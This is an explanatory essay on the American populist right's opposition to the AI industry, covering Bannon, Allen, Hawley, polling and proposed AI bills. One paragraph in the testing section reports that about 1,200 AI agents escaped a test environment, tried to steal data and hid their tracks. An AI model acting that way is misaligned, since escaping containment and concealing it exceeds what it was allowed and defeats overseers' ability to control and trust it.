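# The American populist right's scepticism about AI

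## Who the populist-right critics of AI are, and how many Republicans agree

Since about 2023, and much more forcefully since 2025, a group of national-populist conservatives in the United States has opposed the large artificial intelligence companies and the Republicans allied with them. They argue that these companies threaten American workers, children and self-government. The dispute divides Donald Trump's coalition, because many of these Republican critics are devoted to him. Trump wants American companies to build AI fast, and he has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. Investors and company founders who agree with him have held posts in his administration or advised it from outside.

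The objectors belong to the populist right: conservatives who put national workers, families and borders before free markets and distrust corporate elites. Their opponents make up the tech right, the investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want fast building and light regulation. The best known are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the second of whom Trump made his AI and crypto "czar". By the summer of 2026 the tech right's grip had loosened somewhat. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Sacks had moved to an advisory position, another venture capitalist, Sriram Krishnan, had left the administration, and the White House had begun to put export controls on models it considered dangerous. (Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety work that Sacks attacks,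 so the publication is not a neutral observer of either camp.)

### The people and organisations

Steve Bannon is the loudest of these critics. He was chief strategist in Trump's first White House and now hosts *War Room*, a live-streamed political programme that runs 22 hours a week (Inskeep, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, 2025). He sought no post in the second Trump administration. His influence comes from his audience, which he urges to call members of Congress and work in local party precincts. He says the president is part of that audience.

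Much of *War Room*'s material on AI came from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who became a technology writer and then an editor on the programme. His book *Dark Aeon* attacks transhumanism, the project of using technology to take humans beyond their biological limits.

The leading figure in Congress is Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who writes bills to restrain AI companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, came to the subject through online child safety and Nashville musicians, who want control over imitations of their voices. Salon reported that both senators opposed the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, also opposed it, but only after she had voted for the bill that contained it.

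Tucker Carlson, formerly of Fox News, runs an online interview show, where he has pressed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the moral views built into the company's chatbot. American Compass, a research group that Oren Cass founded in 2020, argues that conservative economic policy should aim for good jobs and stable families, not just cheap goods. The Institute for Family Studies, another research group, studies marriage and child-rearing and has a technology programme led by Michael Toscano.

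Allen told Salon in 2025 that people on the wider right share their alarm to very different degrees. He put the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, who in his view takes the idea of runaway machine intelligence "entirely too seriously", at one end of the range, and ordinary conservatives who know or care little about the technology at the other. In between, he saw large numbers of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims with "enormous apprehension".

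### Humanity first, and its neighbours

These critics all believe that AI policy should put protecting people's worth, work and authority ahead of speed or profit. "Humanity first" can serve as a name for this view, not for an organisation, although Allen was summing up his beliefs as "Humans First" by May 2025 and a campaign group took that name in March 2026.

Progressive critics of the AI companies want some of the same things as the populists, especially limits on corporate power and protection for workers, but disagree with them about nationalism, immigration and many other issues. When Humans First joined a protest against a data center in New Jersey in 2026, Transformer reported that some progressives who had considered attending wrote to a local organiser with misgivings because they associated the group with immigration raids, war and attacks on women's rights.

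AI safety groups work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Allen calls the people in these groups "doomers". He has never accepted that AI will lead to collective ruin, but he shared enough of their worries to work with them. The two outlooks would differ if an AI always obeyed its owners and took over most paid work. A humanity-first conservative would call that a defeat, even though it would be a success on a narrow reading of safety.

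Small-government conservatives also distrust concentrated power, but they mainly fear the state's. The populists are willing to use law against companies, which looks to free-market Republicans like the left's programme in different language. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of an industry-backed political committee, compared the chair of Humans First to a commander at the storming of the Bastille.

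In a January 2026 interview with Bannon, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent of the conservative Daily Signal, described four coalitions on the Republican side competing for Trump's attention (Perrotta, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, 2026). The tech accelerationists, led by Andreessen, want faster development. A populist coalition wants to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing, a national security coalition worries about Chinese influence in AI, and a pro-family coalition worries about suicides, the manipulation of children and deepfake pornography. Mitchell said the last three were united against the first.

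That list is useful for identifying motives, but the camps overlap more than it suggests. Bannon himself belongs in at least two of them, since he wants both a confrontation with China and protection for American jobs. Accelerationists also cite China. Trump gives it as his reason for refusing to slow down, and Sacks has long defended light regulation as the way to win the race. A security hawk could therefore join either side, depending on whether the greater danger seems to be falling behind China or letting American companies sell it what it needs. The list also leaves out free-market conservatives, who may have no stake in AI but dislike regulation on principle.

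### The break with the tech right

The populists and the technology billionaires both backed Trump in 2024, but they fell out publicly over immigration before he took office. The dispute concerned H-1B visas, which allow American employers to hire skilled foreign workers and which technology companies rely on heavily. In late December 2024 Elon Musk, who had spent lavishly on Trump's campaign, wrote on X that he would "go to war" to defend the visas. He argued that they had brought in many of the people who built SpaceX, Tesla and other American companies, including himself. Bannon called Musk "evil".

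Three days before the inauguration, Bannon told Inskeep that American citizens should come first in everything, so companies should find their best engineers among Americans. He called draining other countries of their talent "an imperialist attitude". Trump had proposed stapling a green card to every foreign graduate's diploma, but Bannon wanted to staple an exit visa there instead, valid for one month. Trump sided with Musk, and when Inskeep pointed this out, Bannon replied, "Let's see how that plays out." In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, a partial move towards Bannon's position.

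The visas prompted a wider accusation from Bannon. He calls the heads of the technology companies oligarchs, or "broligarchs", and describes their outlook as "techno-feudalism". He means that a few men with great wealth and control over what people see do not believe in self-government and would rule everyone else as lords ruled tenants. His fight against them is hard to reconcile with his claims in the same interview that Trump had already broken these men, that they came to the inauguration defeated, and that Musk had "very little power". He also praised Musk for his help in the campaign and his plan to cut the federal bureaucracy.

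By mid-2025 AI was at the centre of Bannon's quarrel with Musk. On *War Room* Bannon counted Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and said that "the most irresponsible people" were in charge of the greatest change in human history. He had also called on Trump to nationalise SpaceX. Salon raised the possibility that the dispute over AI was just part of a struggle for influence between two rich and combative men. That may explain some of the hostility, but it does not explain the objections of the senators or of Allen, who opposes transhumanism whoever promotes it.

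Bannon and Sacks disagree about policy and about who speaks for ordinary Americans. Bannon objects to Sacks, as he does to Musk, because he thinks Silicon Valley investors have too much influence in a populist government. Sacks answers that the popular revolt against AI is largely the product of donors' money. In November 2025, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of groups that had received more than $1 billion from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways of doing the most good. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he cited a survey in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

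Sacks was relying on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced the money through hundreds of organisations and calls the result a top-down movement. The spending is real, but the comparison with China cannot show that it caused the distrust, because the two countries differ in almost everything else that might shape an answer, including the freedom to criticise official policy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection to Roytburg: most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires pay to spread. The timing also counts against Sacks. Tech Brew (2025) noted that concern jumped in every group in Pew Research Center's surveys between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and people could try the technology for themselves.

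### What Republicans tell pollsters

Pew, which takes no position on AI policy, asked 5,023 adults between June 9 and 15, 2025 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Anderson and Bishop reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Another 39% in each party felt both equally, according to Mahoning Matters, and only about one in ten was mainly excited. The parties drew level partly because concern among Democrats had risen from 46% in 2023.

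So wariness of AI is common among Republicans. But the survey question did not mention any company or law, so a parent annoyed by AI-written homework could give the same answer as someone who wants to shut down AI labs. Republicans' wariness also coexisted with trust in the government. In a separate Pew survey from March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, probably because a Republican was president. This is a problem for Bannon and Hawley, because many of the voters they hope to rouse already trust the government to handle AI.

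The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found much higher numbers. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, and published the results in *New Poll* (2026) alongside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Bannon, Allen and the Institute for Family Studies endorsed the declaration, as did the American Federation of Teachers. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 73% chose the "pro-human" vision of AI and 14% chose the alternative.

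The wording accounts for a good part of the result. Respondents had to choose between two packages. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, no small group gathers all the power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for the harm they do. In the second, progress moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. A voter who cares about only one item in the first package, such as protecting children, has a reason to pick all of it. The first package includes no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead, and the second offers no benefit beyond speed. Neither package fits someone who wants both quick development and strict rules for children's chatbots.

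Other questions in the survey asked whether voters agreed with a single principle, such as that operators must be able to shut a powerful system down promptly (83% of all voters agreed). People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so this format also pushes figures up. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions. The same caution applies to the finding that 77% of Republicans want guardrails on AI, which Humans First often quotes and which comes from the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation. The Future of Life Institute's result is still evidence that few Trump voters will defend light regulation when someone spells it out, but it doesn't show how many would back a particular bill.

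The most useful recent figures come from the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. It found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Republican sample of 669 included people who only lean towards the party and had a margin of error of 4.7 points (AP-NORC, 2026), so the true share of Republicans could be anywhere from about 49% to 59%.

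The 22-point gap is much larger than the near tie Pew found in 2025, but the questions differ, so the two results don't establish a trend. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also shows greater concern among Democrats. In that September poll, 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious". Many Republicans worry about AI, then, but they are less likely than Democrats to worry intensely.

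Republicans and Democrats agree on some aims. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal of government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, with similar shares in both parties. Those are the populists' two main themes. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and competition with China, which are the tech right's themes. Many Republicans seem to share some of both sides' views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who feared that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but who added that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

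People can also be concerned about an issue without voting on it. In October 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. The economy came first with 85%, while 35% chose AI, which ranked behind the cost of living, health care and the war with Iran, as reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The 35% is a generous measure of AI's importance to voters, since respondents could name as many issues as they liked.

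Data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, may matter more to voters than AI in general, because they are built in particular towns. Quinnipiac University found in September that 72% of adults opposed one in their own community. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Data centers were a campaign issue in the Ohio Senate race, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won against the Republican Jon Husted. CBS News exit polling (2026) found that voters who opposed having one nearby favored Brown. That should worry Republicans, but it does not prove that data centers decided the race, because people who already preferred Brown may have been more likely to oppose the buildings.

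## Why they object: human nature, faith, family, work and power

The leaders of the populist right's campaign have broad objections that don't depend on the noise or electricity bills that can lead a family to oppose a nearby data center. Some of these objections concern what AI companies want human beings to become, while others concern children and workers.

### Human nature

Allen made his case against transhumanism in *Dark Aeon* (2023), for which Bannon wrote the foreword. The book describes transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and treats the smartphone as an early stage of it, in passages that Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes at length. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

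1. Human nature has a worth that people receive and do not make for themselves.
2. The leading builders of AI want to surpass human nature or merge it with machines.
3. To treat human nature as something to surpass is to attack its worth.

The builders' project is therefore an attack on human worth. Allen considers this a conservative argument in the plainest sense. He told the British podcast Hearts of Oak (2023) that there is "nothing more conservative than wanting to conserve Homo sapiens".

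Most of the evidence about the builders' aims comes from their own statements. Altman has said that avoiding a conflict between people and AI would take "some version of a merge", and Musk said in 2018 that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aspired to a "symbiosis" with AI. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent systems, wants to delay having children until implants can augment their intelligence.

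Still, these are a few men at the top of a large industry. Jon Stokes, who co-founded an AI writing company, says in The Blaze's *Silicon Rebellion* that many people who work in AI, himself included, dislike transhumanism. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* calls it a "fringe notion" and mostly a harmless hobby of rich men who want to live longer. It says populists have exaggerated it because they need an enemy to replace communism. That goes too far, given that some of the industry's leaders hold the notion. But a company whose head hopes to merge with a machine may still spend nearly all its effort selling software to offices.

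In his September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of nationalist conservatives in Washington, Hawley said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". He can make this argument without proving what Altman or Musk wants, but he needs evidence of what AI does to people, and quotations from transhumanists don't provide that.

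The idea of given worth also presents a problem. If people's worth does not come from their abilities, it is hard to see how they could lose it by gaining new ones. A woman with a chip in her brain would matter as much as before. Allen therefore needs to argue, as he does, that enhancement would lead the powerful to treat everyone else as inferior. He expects "legacy humans", those who refuse to merge, to be shut out of ordinary life, and he points to Altman's suggestion that such people could live in an "exclusion zone".

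Allen debated three transhumanists online in October 2023: Natasha Vita-More, who helped found the movement, the philosopher Max More, and Nell Watson, who lectures on machine intelligence. Humanity Plus, which hosted the debate, argued in *Experts Debate Leading Conservative* (2023) that humans have always used technology to overcome their limits, and that people can find a tool useful without worshipping it. It traced transhumanism to the Renaissance and the Enlightenment rather than to any religion, and called it humanitarian at its core. This is a good reply to the idea of a fixed human nature, since making tools is itself a central part of being human, but it does less to answer Allen's worry about people who would rather not take part.

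Allen does not oppose brain implants that restore speech, even though they join a person to a machine as literally as anything in *Dark Aeon*. *Does Neuralink's Intent Matter?* (Towey, 2025) describes Brad Smith, a father of three who has the nerve disease ALS and can neither speak nor use his hands. A Neuralink implant lets him type by thinking, and he narrated a video about it in an AI recreation of his own voice. Allen writes of the "obvious benefit" of letting such a patient talk to his family again. But he objects that the technology "won't stop with healing", because Musk and Tom Oxley, of the rival company Synchron, have both said they ultimately want to enhance healthy people.

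So the electrodes themselves cannot be what is wrong. Several writers close to Allen's view draw the line between repair and improvement. Salvo's *Bot Dreams* separates pacemakers and insulin pumps from the transhumanist project, and Brad Littlejohn of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, whose work The New Atlantis publishes, wants to turn technology from "hacking humans" toward healing them. This distinction allows Smith's implant but not a memory chip for a healthy student. It is harder to apply to a polio vaccine, which most conservatives welcome even though it gives a healthy child a resistance that nature did not.

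Allen admitted on The Federalist's radio programme in 2023 that he did not have a very good answer to where to draw the line. He suggested asking who gets more out of a technology, the user or the company, and what life would look like after decades of it. Those questions distinguish the two implants better than an appeal to nature does. Smith gains a voice whatever anyone else does. A healthy office worker with a faster brain mainly gains an edge over colleagues, who must then get the implant too. Once everyone has it, the edge is gone and anyone who refuses is at a serious disadvantage. This version of the argument does not depend on religious belief or on anyone having bad intentions. However, it does not work against an enhancement that would benefit each person regardless of who else had it, such as lifelong protection from dementia.

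Using brain implants to repair injury or illness need not lead to using them for enhancement. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) argues for medical brain implants but explicitly sets aside consumer gadgets and "speculative enhancement", and regulators could hold to the same limit. Investors who funded medical trials in the hope of a mass market will push against it.

Allen nonetheless doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. In The Blaze's *The cyborg future is coming*, he suggests that talk of "god-like" AI is probably a "sales pitch", though he thinks the machines will have real power and that people will treat them as deities. He told The Federalist that the future might resemble *Idiocracy*, a comedy about a population grown stupid, more than *The Matrix*. He sounds the alarm anyway because he thinks a single successful transhumanist scheme could change everything, even if most fail.

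### Faith

Allen's belief that human worth is given clearly comes from Christianity, though he hesitates to call himself a Christian because he finds the demands of forgiveness and charity so hard to meet. Bannon, who is less reserved, told The Blaze that the Holy Spirit is what makes people like God, and that with AI "this is man doing it". He has also called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, and Allen told Salon that Bannon means this much more literally than Allen would. In the Gospels, Jesus says God will not forgive blasphemy against the Spirit, so anyone who accepts Bannon's charge has little reason to bargain over safety standards.

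Other religious conservatives share the theology but reach milder conclusions. Rachel Bovard, a programme director at the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington group that trains and supports conservatives, told the 2025 conference that transhumanism repeats the serpent's promise in Eden that "ye shall be as gods". She also worries that chatbots could act as "portals" for evil. But she supports AI research and the use of AI in health care and transport, and she wants the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries. She objects when AI replaces human knowledge, relationships or craft instead of assisting them.

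The churches' statements are closer to Bovard than to Bannon. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, published an evangelical statement of principles that welcomed AI as a tool and denied that any machine could have human worth or moral agency. The convention resolved in 2023 that people's value comes from bearing God's image, not from what they contribute. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 doctrinal note on AI and human intelligence, likewise bases a person's dignity on being created by God, not on skills or achievements. It warns against making an idol of AI, but also treats science as a way in which people cooperate with God in creation. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers in response to the first industrial revolution, and AI was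 bringing another. All these bodies hold that human worth is given by God, but none concludes that building AI is blasphemous.

Hawley uses the theology to argue against rule by an elite. He began his conference speech with Gilgamesh, the king in the Mesopotamian epic who seeks a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. Hawley said that people are "creatures, not gods", and he thought their frailty made them humble and compassionate. He then quoted Julian Huxley, the biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism", as saying that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley found the words "a few of us" revealing because he thought a project to transcend the common human condition must end in contempt for common people. He concluded that because there is only one God, "we allow no man or class of men ..." (Senator Hawley's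 office, 2025).

Huxley's support for eugenics is not evidence of what today's engineers believe, and a cure for ageing might become as ordinary as antibiotics. Hawley's argument about equality is stronger, because an atheist could agree that no small group should acquire abilities or machines that let it permanently ignore how everyone else votes.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, has made an opposing Christian argument, which implies that people calling for a stop to AI are more dangerous than those building it. In interviews and in lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he argued that the Antichrist, the false ruler whom Christians expect before the end of the world, would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe. People frightened of nuclear war, engineered disease or AI would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's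 first letter to the Thessalonians, and that government would halt science to keep its promise.

Thiel's argument applies to a global authority strong enough to police every laboratory. It is a weak objection to a Missouri senator who wants Americans to be able to sue a chatbot company, or to Bannon, who detests world government as much as Thiel does. Thiel's critics can also reply that a ruler bent on total control would find surveillance software useful, and that Palantir sells software to armies and police forces. Bovard's more practical complaint was that Thiel does not share her values. "I don't like Peter Thiel being at the head of my coalition," she told The Blaze.

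### Whose morality does the model follow?

Tucker Carlson applied the religious objection to the chatbot itself when he interviewed Altman in September 2025. A chatbot that advises hundreds of millions of people has to take some view of right and wrong, and Carlson asked where OpenAI had got that view and who had approved it. Altman said the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and others who think about the ethics of technology, and had written rules for the model's behaviour. He wanted the model to reflect something like the collective moral view of its users, with room for individuals to differ, rather than his own morality. When Carlson pressed him on who was accountable, Altman said that he was.

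These answers are candid but not very reassuring, because users around the world disagree about abortion, God and assisted suicide. Someone has to decide how to combine their views, and that decision depends on that person's own judgement. OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged the problem years earlier in their paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper, which Stokes quotes, says that training had fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general.

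Carlson's question is just as awkward for the populists, however, because every model reflects somebody's morality, including one built by a conservative. Musk started his company xAI partly to offer an alternative to chatbots that he considered "woke", but Allen does not trust xAI either. If officials chose the values instead, the other party would get to choose them once it won an election. The remaining options are to have many competing models or to require companies to publish the values they train into their models.

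### Family

The argument about family needs fewer assumptions about the distant future:

1. Children learn to love, argue and take responsibility from people who have lasting duties to them, such as parents, friends and teachers.
2. AI companions and tutors take up time and trust that would otherwise go to those people.
3. The companies that make them profit from attention and have no such duties.

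Therefore society should not let the companies take over these roles. This conclusion depends on both the first claim, which hardly anyone disputes, and the second, which is a matter of evidence.

The Institute for Family Studies has tried to supply evidence that AI companions are displacing human relationships. In a survey of 2,000 Americans under 40, which it published with the polling firm YouGov in November 2024, 1% said that they already had an AI friend and 10% were open to having one. A quarter thought that AI could replace real-life romance. The figures show that some respondents could imagine such relationships, but they do not show displacement. Very few had an AI friend, and those who expected other people to fall for chatbots had not necessarily done so themselves. Use may have grown in the two years since then, but even a later survey that found heavy users were lonelier would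 not show whether the loneliness or the chatbot came first. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or randomly assign some of them to use a companion, and measure the hours they spent with friends and family.

Populist politicians rely more on particular cases. Hawley told the conference that Meta's internal documents had permitted its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and that ChatGPT had encouraged a troubled teenager to kill himself. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. The second allegation comes from a lawsuit by the boy's parents, and OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Such cases are a strong reason to require safeguards for minors, as Hawley's chatbot legislation does, but they do not establish that a companion chatbot that avoids such behaviour harms an ordinary child.

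Allen argues against AI tutors. He told The Federalist that a child who learns from the earliest age that a machine has most of the answers, and often the best ones, will come to treat it as a mentor and trusted companion. When people compare AI to the printing press, he answers that the press brought wars and upheaval. He also fears that children will never master the skills that kept civilisation going, and will be helpless if the systems fail. But a pupil whose school cannot find a physics teacher loses no human mentor by using an AI tutor. The harm depends on what the tutor replaces, so Bovard's distinction between assisting people and substituting for them is more useful here than a general suspicion of screens.

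The Institute's Michael Toscano rejects the argument that the race with China leaves no room for such scruples. He told the 2025 conference that the official case for acceleration, beating China and growing the economy, offers a "barren life" that asks parents to give up a happier future for their children. He is arguing about what national strength is for, and he will persuade people who think the race can be won at a lower speed, but not those who expect a Chinese victory to be worse for those same children.

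### Work and power

The economic argument has the widest appeal, and it has the most steps that can fail:

1. AI companies mean to build machines that can do most paid work.
2. They will succeed quickly enough that many people lose their jobs and cannot find others as good.
3. The owners of the machines will keep most of the gains, and political power will follow the money.
4. Workers cannot prevent this through the market, so the state must act.

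The companies have largely conceded that they intend AI to do work people now do. OpenAI's charter defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman told Carlson that people in customer service would lose their jobs to AI, and Amodei has predicted that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years.

Such forecasts also help to raise money. The economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a critic of the industry, told Salon that many of its warnings were effectively marketing. Stokes agrees that the heads of AI companies have a financial reason to say these things. But his own firm has stopped hiring programmers below the most senior ranks because AI does the juniors' work, and the software company Salesforce has cut 4,000 support staff. Even without mass unemployment, if companies hire no beginners,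 nobody will be ready to replace the experts when they retire.

Hawley goes further. He warned that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", and said that only humans should drive cars and trucks. The timing is implausible, since companies would need years to replace their fleets. By Allen's account, a ban would also keep safer vehicles off the roads. He told Hearts of Oak in 2023 that self-driving cars already had fewer accidents than human drivers, and that public acceptance and legal liability were holding them back. Allen still distrusts them, because a government that could switch off every truck could also stop a truckers' protest. Anyone who makes this argument about freedom has to say how many road deaths they would accept to protect that freedom.

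Oren Cass is much less inclined than Bannon to expect mass job loss. In *The Once and Future Worker* (2018), he argued that automation is another name for rising productivity, which is how wages grow in the long run, and that predictions of a workless future had little support in the data. He blamed economic policy for workers' troubles. Bannon warned in May 2025 that AI would gut the entry-level jobs that people in their twenties depend on. Cass's view implies that the state should help workers gain enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains from automation, while Bannon's implies that it should limit the technology. Cass wrote before ChatGPT, about much less capable technology, so his reading of the data does not settle what AI will do to jobs now.

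Cass's organisation nonetheless gave Hawley a platform at its 2026 gala. He asked Republicans to become "the party of the worker and the family and the small town" instead of the party of the boardroom, American Compass reported. That June he took the same message to the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, and accused "mega corporations" of losing their moral compass. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) also describes his bill, which had just passed the House, to stop employers from dragging out contract talks.

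The American Conservative, which takes the populists' side on immigration, attacks this programme. It argues that robots could pick fruit and AI could do much of the coding that companies now give to H-1B visa holders, so curbing automation would help employers who want cheap foreign labour. It adds that unions back amnesty for migrants and much else that Trump's voters oppose. Bannon has no easy answer to the point about visas. He can reply that removing foreign workers from a factory is no victory if it employs no Americans either, but he then has to admit that immigration was not the only threat to American jobs.

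Free-market economists have a more general reply, and the libertarian journalist Henry Hazlitt gave the classic version in *Economics in One Lesson* (1946). Hazlitt argued that when a machine lets a coat-maker employ fewer people, the owner spends or invests the savings, or competition turns them into lower prices and customers spend the difference on something else. Either way, the money creates work elsewhere. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market research group, is similarly hopeful about technology. In *Luddites Lament*, published in Faster, Please!, he dismissed Hawley's speech as "Down Wing", his term for politics based on fear of growth and change.

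Hazlitt's reasoning explains why two centuries of machinery did not leave everyone idle. But it depends on the new spending going to tasks that people still do better or more cheaply than machines, and general-purpose AI puts that in doubt. It also largely leaves out who receives the gains. Amodei shares the populists' concern about this. He told an interviewer that democracy depends on the average person having leverage through creating economic value, and that inequality becomes frightening without that leverage.

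Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, argued for growth in a debate with Allen in Dallas on September 9, 2026. He placed AI in an American tradition of getting richer through new technology: "We have Kitty Hawk, we have 747s, we built the railroads." He compared the complaints about AI to "Black Lives Matter hysteria" and suggested that Chinese "psyops" were behind them. Allen pointed out that this claim relied in part on a report about 200 accounts that few people had seen. Smith (2026) wrote in *AI loses a Dallas debate* that Lonsdale seemed surprised to be on the defensive for most of the evening.

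The railroad example supports Allen more than Lonsdale may have intended. The railroads made the country richer, but they also charged isolated farmers as much as they could, until a revolt by those farmers helped bring about federal regulation in 1887. Allen's main complaint in Dallas was similar to the farmers'. He said people like him were subject to decisions by billionaires, "and we were not consulted". He told the audience that the only solution was "big daddy gummint", although in 2023 he had expected American consumers to settle most of these questions by choosing what to buy.

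## What Hawley would put into law

Hawley has proposed AI laws since 2023, well before Allen demanded government action in Dallas. He usually has a Democrat as his partner, and none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. The bill that has made the most visible progress would keep children away from companion chatbots, and it won a unanimous vote in committee. His proposals rely on very different legal tools. Some would let officials examine a system before the public can use it, while others would apply to a company only after somebody gets hurt.

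### Licences

Hawley took up the idea of licensing AI during a series of hearings held in 2023 by the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. At the first hearing, in May, Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Hawley was doubtful. He said that agencies usually fall under the control of the industries they supervise, and he asked why Congress should not simply let people sue.

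By September, however, Hawley had accepted licensing. The framework he and Blumenthal published that month would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they built advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or systems for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to test its models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework would also have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

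The framework was an outline, and the two senators never turned all of it into law. They had already put the Section 230 part into a short, separate bill. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill without a recorded vote, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and one objection was enough to stop it.

Libertarians say licensing protects companies that already dominate a market. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over millions of customers, which a new rival cannot do. Altman's enthusiasm for a licensing agency made many of them more suspicious. Hawley made a version of the same complaint in his remark about captured agencies, and the framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to address it. Those rules might restrain an official who hopes for a job at OpenAI, but they would not reduce the cost of complying.

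### Mandatory testing

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, numbered S. 2938. It would work in five steps:

1. The law would apply to any "advanced" AI system, meaning one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros).
2. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over what the department requested. That could include the system's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to copy it.
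3. Nobody could release the system, including as a free download, without having met those duties.
4. Anyone who broke these rules would pay a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, or at least $365 million over a year.
5. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licences.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its staff would attack the systems as a skilled criminal might, and estimate the chance of several kinds of "adverse AI incident". These include loss of control, use by a foreign enemy and "a significant erosion" of healthy labour markets. A bill written only by AI safety groups might well have left out the last of these. The department would also have to draw up options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

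S. 2938 does not require models to pass its tests. A developer that handed over everything required could release a model even if the department's testers found it dangerous, and Congress would have to pass another law to block the release. The bill is therefore much milder than the 2023 framework, under which a company could have lost its licence. Hawley presented the bill as a way to inform Congress and the public, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

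Some of those who fear AI most thought the bill did too little before a system's release. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction, praised the bill but regretted that it did not require disclosure before a company began training a system or used one internally. The department could still ask for information early, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a large training run as a developer. But officials would have to know about the run first, and no clause requires the company to tell them.

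A rule about release cannot prevent an accident that happens during testing, and this gap came to matter in July 2026. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a site where developers share models.

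### Which models the threshold would miss

The definition in the first step causes more trouble. Computing power is easy to count before anyone knows what a model can do, but the amount needed for a given level of ability falls as engineers find better methods. Suppose it falls by two-thirds each year. The Act would cover a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations. A year later, a company could build an equally capable model, just as able to help a hacker, with 10^26 operations. The Act would not cover that model, because its definition starts above that number. After another year, about 3.3 × 10^25 operations would be enough.

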